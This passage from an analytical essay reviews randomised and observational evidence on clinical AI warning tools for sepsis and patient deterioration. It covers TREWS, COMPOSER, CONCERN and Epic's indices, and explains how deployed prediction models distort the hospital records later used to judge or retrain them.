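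Among the 598 patients in the analysis, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and 3.0 hours without it. Patients with the flag also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days against 22.5), and they did not receive more fluids or antibiotics overall. Hospital Healthcare reports that the difference in hospital deaths was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Because the same doctors treated both groups, a flag on one patient may have made them more alert to sepsis in the next, which would make the measured benefit smaller than the true one.

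A trial published in 2023 tested what happens after a clinician agrees with an alert. It enrolled patients only when a clinician had acknowledged that sepsis was likely. Software then checked whether the patient had received the three-hour bundle, a set of early steps that guidelines recommend, including blood cultures and antibiotics. If a step was still missing within an hour of its deadline, the software paged the responsible clinician, but only in alternating weeks.

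| Patients with a step overdue | Pages sent (670) | No pages (707) |
|---|---|---|
| All bundle steps ordered in time | 29.6% | 21.1% |
| All bundle steps delivered in time | 22.7% | 17.1% |
| Antibiotics stopped within 48 hours | 35.1% | 33.4% |
| Died within 28 days | 8.4% | 8.3% |

The pages helped, but about 70% of the patients whose clinician got one still did not have the full set of orders on time. A clinician already believed these patients had sepsis, so a more accurate prediction could have added little. The death rates provide almost no evidence either way because there were so few patients. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about three percentage points lower to three higher. Alternating weeks also has a weakness as a design, since the same staff work in both kinds of week and can work out which kind they are in.

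The row on antibiotics is relevant to the last step, whether the action helps the patient. Doctors stopped antibiotics within two days for about a third of the patients, and more than two thirds had no organism in any culture. Sepsis can occur with negative cultures, but many of these patients would probably have gained little from faster treatment.

Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, pooled seven randomised trials with 3,409 septic patients. The odds of death with an alert were 0.84 times those without, but the interval (0.60 to 1.18) includes no effect and a modest harm. The ratio is close to SCREEN's, and the two estimates are independent because the search for trials ended before SCREEN appeared. Their similarity is mild support for a real benefit. Patients received antibiotics about five minutes sooner on average,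 which is too small a gain to explain that benefit.

### Warnings of general decline

Other tools warn that a patient is getting worse, whatever the cause. *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested one on an 85-bed cardiology and heart surgery ward. Software combined continuous heart and breathing signals into a risk score, and a screen showed how the score was changing. The trial assigned 10,422 visits, in clusters, to beds with the display on or off. Staff received training but no instructions on what to do when a score rose.

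The score picked out sicker patients. Those with a large spike stayed in hospital for 6.8 days on average, against 3.4 for the others. But the display did not change how long patients went without an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an urgent transfer to intensive care.

Clinicians also moved 11% of patients into or out of the display beds, and sicker patients tended to go to beds with the display on. Keim-Malpass and colleagues dropped these patients from the analysis when they moved, which weakens the randomized comparison. The moves also suggest that staff thought the display was worth having, even though the trial found no benefit.

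A trial of a system called CONCERN had much better results. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check them more often, even before the vital signs change. CONCERN's model detects such patterns in how nurses document their work and warns the whole care team. Across 74 hospital units, 0.55% of patients died with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Patient Safety Solutions gives the adjusted risk of death as 0.64 times the usual rate, over 60,893 hospital stays. The trial assigned units rather than individual patients, so some of the gap may reflect existing differences between units.

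CONCERN is the best evidence in these trials that missing context matters. Its gain came from adding one more kind of input, nurses' judgement, to a narrow model. Ordinary warning scores do not measure that judgement, and a doctor may not know that a nurse is worried. By contrast, doctors already knew about the suspicions that leaked into Epic's first sepsis model.

In the third trial, software read electrocardiograms and warned physicians about patients at high risk of dying. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) covers 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio was 0.83, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.99 that almost includes 1, or no effect. Most of the benefit was in patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, who received more intensive care. Among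 them, 0.2% died of heart causes with the alert and 2.4% without it. This reduction of more than 90% is too large to take at face value, and its very wide interval (0.01 to 0.56) indicates that it is based on few deaths. The researchers could not fully explain how the alerts reduced mortality.

### Studies without random assignment

The best-known positive result for a sepsis alert comes from TREWS, a Johns Hopkins system whose alerts clinicians usually answered. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and that the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within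 three hours than when they did not. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients.

Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so the study measures the benefit of a quick response, not of the software. A response may have been slow because the patient's illness was confusing or the ward was short of staff, and either could raise the risk of death by itself. Adjustment can remove such differences only if they were recorded.

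*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 Korean study, has the same weakness in a plainer form. It compared 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with 1,497 whom they did not. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group (about 15 patients) and 2.07% of the second (about 31). But if a patient's heart stopped an hour after the alert, staff may not have had time to reassess or treat them first, which would put them in the second group. If this happened in ten of the 31 arrests, about two thirds of the gap would be an artefact of the grouping.

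Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied COMPOSER, the San Diego model that sends its alerts to nurses, in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. They compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the alert with 1,152 from the 145 days after it, and report a death rate 1.9 percentage points lower. The observed rate fell only from 10.3% to 9.5%. The 1.9 points is the difference between 9.5% and 11.4%, the level to which a time-series model estimated the rate would have risen without the alert. Such a rise is plausible because the five months ran from December to April, but the study had no comparison hospital without the alert to confirm it. The fall was significant at one of the two emergency departments and not at the other.

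The alert may also have changed who counted as septic, because it prompts the cultures and antibiotics on which the Sepsis-3 definition partly depends. By the published counts, there were 7.2 septic patients a day before the alert and 7.9 after it. If the extra patients were mild cases who would not have been counted earlier, and none of them died, the death rate among the remaining patients after the alert would be about 10.5%, no better than before. But the two groups had similar organ-failure scores and lactate levels, which is evidence against this explanation, and winter infections could account for the extra patients.

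Sending a warning directly to a team whose job is to respond is a stronger intervention. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, did this at 11 hospitals with the Epic Deterioration Index, which automatically alerted the rapid response team when a patient reached the highest risk category. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

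The unadjusted odds of death fell by 24% and the adjusted odds by 18%, so a change in the mix of patients explains part of the improvement. More frequent measurement could also explain part of it. If nurses measured vital signs more often after the training, more patients with a brief bad reading would have reached the score's top category, making that group healthier on average. The senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, credits "the partnership around the algorithm" for the benefit.

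Before-and-after studies can easily overstate a tool's benefit. At four NHS trusts in England, deaths among patients with serious infections fell after the trusts introduced digital sepsis screening. After adjustment for existing trends and the mix of patients, only one trust had a statistically significant fall.

A regression discontinuity design avoids much of this. It compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be almost identical apart from the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* applied this design to the same Epic score on four general medical units, where an alert led nurses and doctors to discuss the patient. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that in this study, the share of patients at the threshold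 who needed an escalation in care, such as a rapid response call or a transfer to intensive care, was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, not to the sickest, who score far above it.

More rapid response calls were part of the remedy in New Jersey, whereas fewer calls were a sign of success in this study. Both results can hold, since an early conversation at the bedside may make an emergency call unnecessary, but a hospital cannot judge such a tool by its call rate without deciding what the calls are for.

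### Crude rules and better predictors

In the sepsis trials, better predictors did not produce bigger gains, which suggests that outcomes do not depend mainly on prediction. In a cluster-randomised trial at a Thai hospital, also described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a machine-learning model had an AUROC of 0.93, far better than qSOFA. Its alerts cut the median time from triage to antibiotics from 50 minutes to 46. In Cleveland, Epic's much-criticised first model saved about 42 minutes.

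The Thai hospital already treated half its patients within 50 minutes, which left little for any alert to improve, while the typical patient in Cleveland waited three hours. Cleveland also brought in a pharmacist, who could help get the drug to the bedside. Each hospital's baseline speed and its response to the alert probably mattered more than the difference between the models.

A stepped-wedge trial of an alert for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, supports the same conclusion. The alert used two machine-learning models, and 39.0% of patients met the main treatment goal when staff could see it, compared with 38.9% when they could not. SCREEN's three-item rule had a much larger effect on what staff did, at least for fluids. The Virginia display had a working predictor but required no response, and it had no measurable benefit. The electrocardiogram trial is a counterexample,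 because its benefit depended on software finding a risk that physicians had presumably missed.

None of these trials randomly assigned wards to a crude rule or a better predictor while keeping the response to alerts the same, so the two can only be compared across different hospitals and patients. The Colorado comparison of Epic's first model with an older warning score measured accuracy, not patient outcomes. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, contrasts Epic's model with TREWS and concludes that no single cause explains the difference. The main possible reason it gives is that the TREWS developers worked with nurses and doctors from the start. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that, because of such feedback, TREWS waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting staff at one hospital. The developers accepted somewhat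 later alerts there because clinicians found them more useful.

A trial that holds the predictor constant would help, and Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* describes one with 25,668 patients. The trial uses a simple rule based on signs of inflammation and tests alerts to nurses and to prescribers in a four-group design.

### How a tool changes its own records

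Once staff act on a model's warnings, nobody can tell from the hospital's records what would have happened without them. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would go on to organ failure, and misses another 20 who would. Its PPV is 40% and its sensitivity is 67%. If staff treat every flagged patient early and prevent organ failure in half of the 40, the records will contain 20 true alerts out of 100 and 20 missed cases. The PPV will then appear to be 20% and the sensitivity 50%, although the warnings are as good as before. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might switch off a tool that was helping patients. Ansari and colleagues (2025) describe this difficulty in monitoring prediction models that are already in use.

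Retraining on those records would make the problem worse, because the new model would learn that patients with these signs are fairly safe, just as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was protective.

With sepsis, the records can also be wrong in the opposite direction, because the orders that an alert prompts can make a doubtful warning look correct. Both effects can occur on the same ward, and which is larger cannot be determined from the measured accuracy.

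Pessimistic predictions are more dangerous. Suppose a score divides 200 very ill patients into two equal groups, and doctors stop offering intensive care to the high-risk group because the outlook seems poor.

| | Everyone gets full treatment | Doctors limit treatment for high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 patients with high scores | 50 | 80 |
| Deaths among 100 patients with low scores | 10 | 10 |
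| AUROC of the score | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The thirty additional deaths make the score look more accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) call models with this effect harmful self-fulfilling prophecies and prove that a model can harm patients and still rank them well by risk. Epic's End-of-Life Care Index could have this effect if doctors used it to limit treatment instead of to start a conversation about what the patient wants.

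A calibration check would reveal a change in the example, since the score predicted 50 deaths and 80 occurred. But a poorly calibrated score is usually refitted, and this one would then predict an 80% risk and seem to justify the doctors' decision. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has changed no outcomes and so was not useful for decisions. Stable calibration is therefore the wrong test of whether a model has succeeded.

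The cleanest way to monitor a tool is to keep hiding its alerts for a random share of patients or wards, as the Cleveland and Saudi trials did. Outcomes among patients whose alerts are hidden show how accurate the warnings are when nobody acts on them, and comparing outcomes between the groups shows whether acting helps. Hiding alerts is easy to defend while their benefit is uncertain, but not once it is clear. A regression discontinuity analysis is a reasonable substitute, because patients just above and just below the alert threshold are similar. Hospitals can also track each step, such as how many alerts staff open and how soon treatment follows, to at least find where a failure occurs.

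### What a broader model would change

At least one randomised trial has tested a general model in sepsis care, though the model did not issue alerts about patients. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026) had a language model read charts in San Diego and judge whether care had met SEP-1, the Medicare standard. The model agreed with expert reviewers 92% of the time. A random group of the 66 emergency physicians in the trial received quick feedback based on its judgments. Their care met the standard in 82.9% of cases, compared with 70.1% for the other physicians, but deaths and intensive care admissions did not differ significantly.

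The trial had 301 patients, too few to detect a realistic difference in deaths. The largest gain was in completing a large dose of fluid. Meeting that part of the standard depends heavily on how doctors document it, so some of the improvement may come from changes in documentation rather than care. Still, the language model was useful in the later steps because it showed physicians what they had left undone.

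A more general model does not solve the problem of altered records. Epic trained Curiosity, its general record model, on charts from hospitals that were using alerts and risk scores, so the training data include the effects of past warnings. The model will learn that flagged patients often recover, but the data don't show how many would have recovered without treatment. If it were also trained on clinical notes, its predictions could reflect doctors' pessimism.

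A language model might recognise that the table is misleading, just as it might question the asthma weight. But it would need records of similar patients who received full treatment to estimate how many of the 80 would have lived, and no new records of that kind are made once every doctor follows the score.
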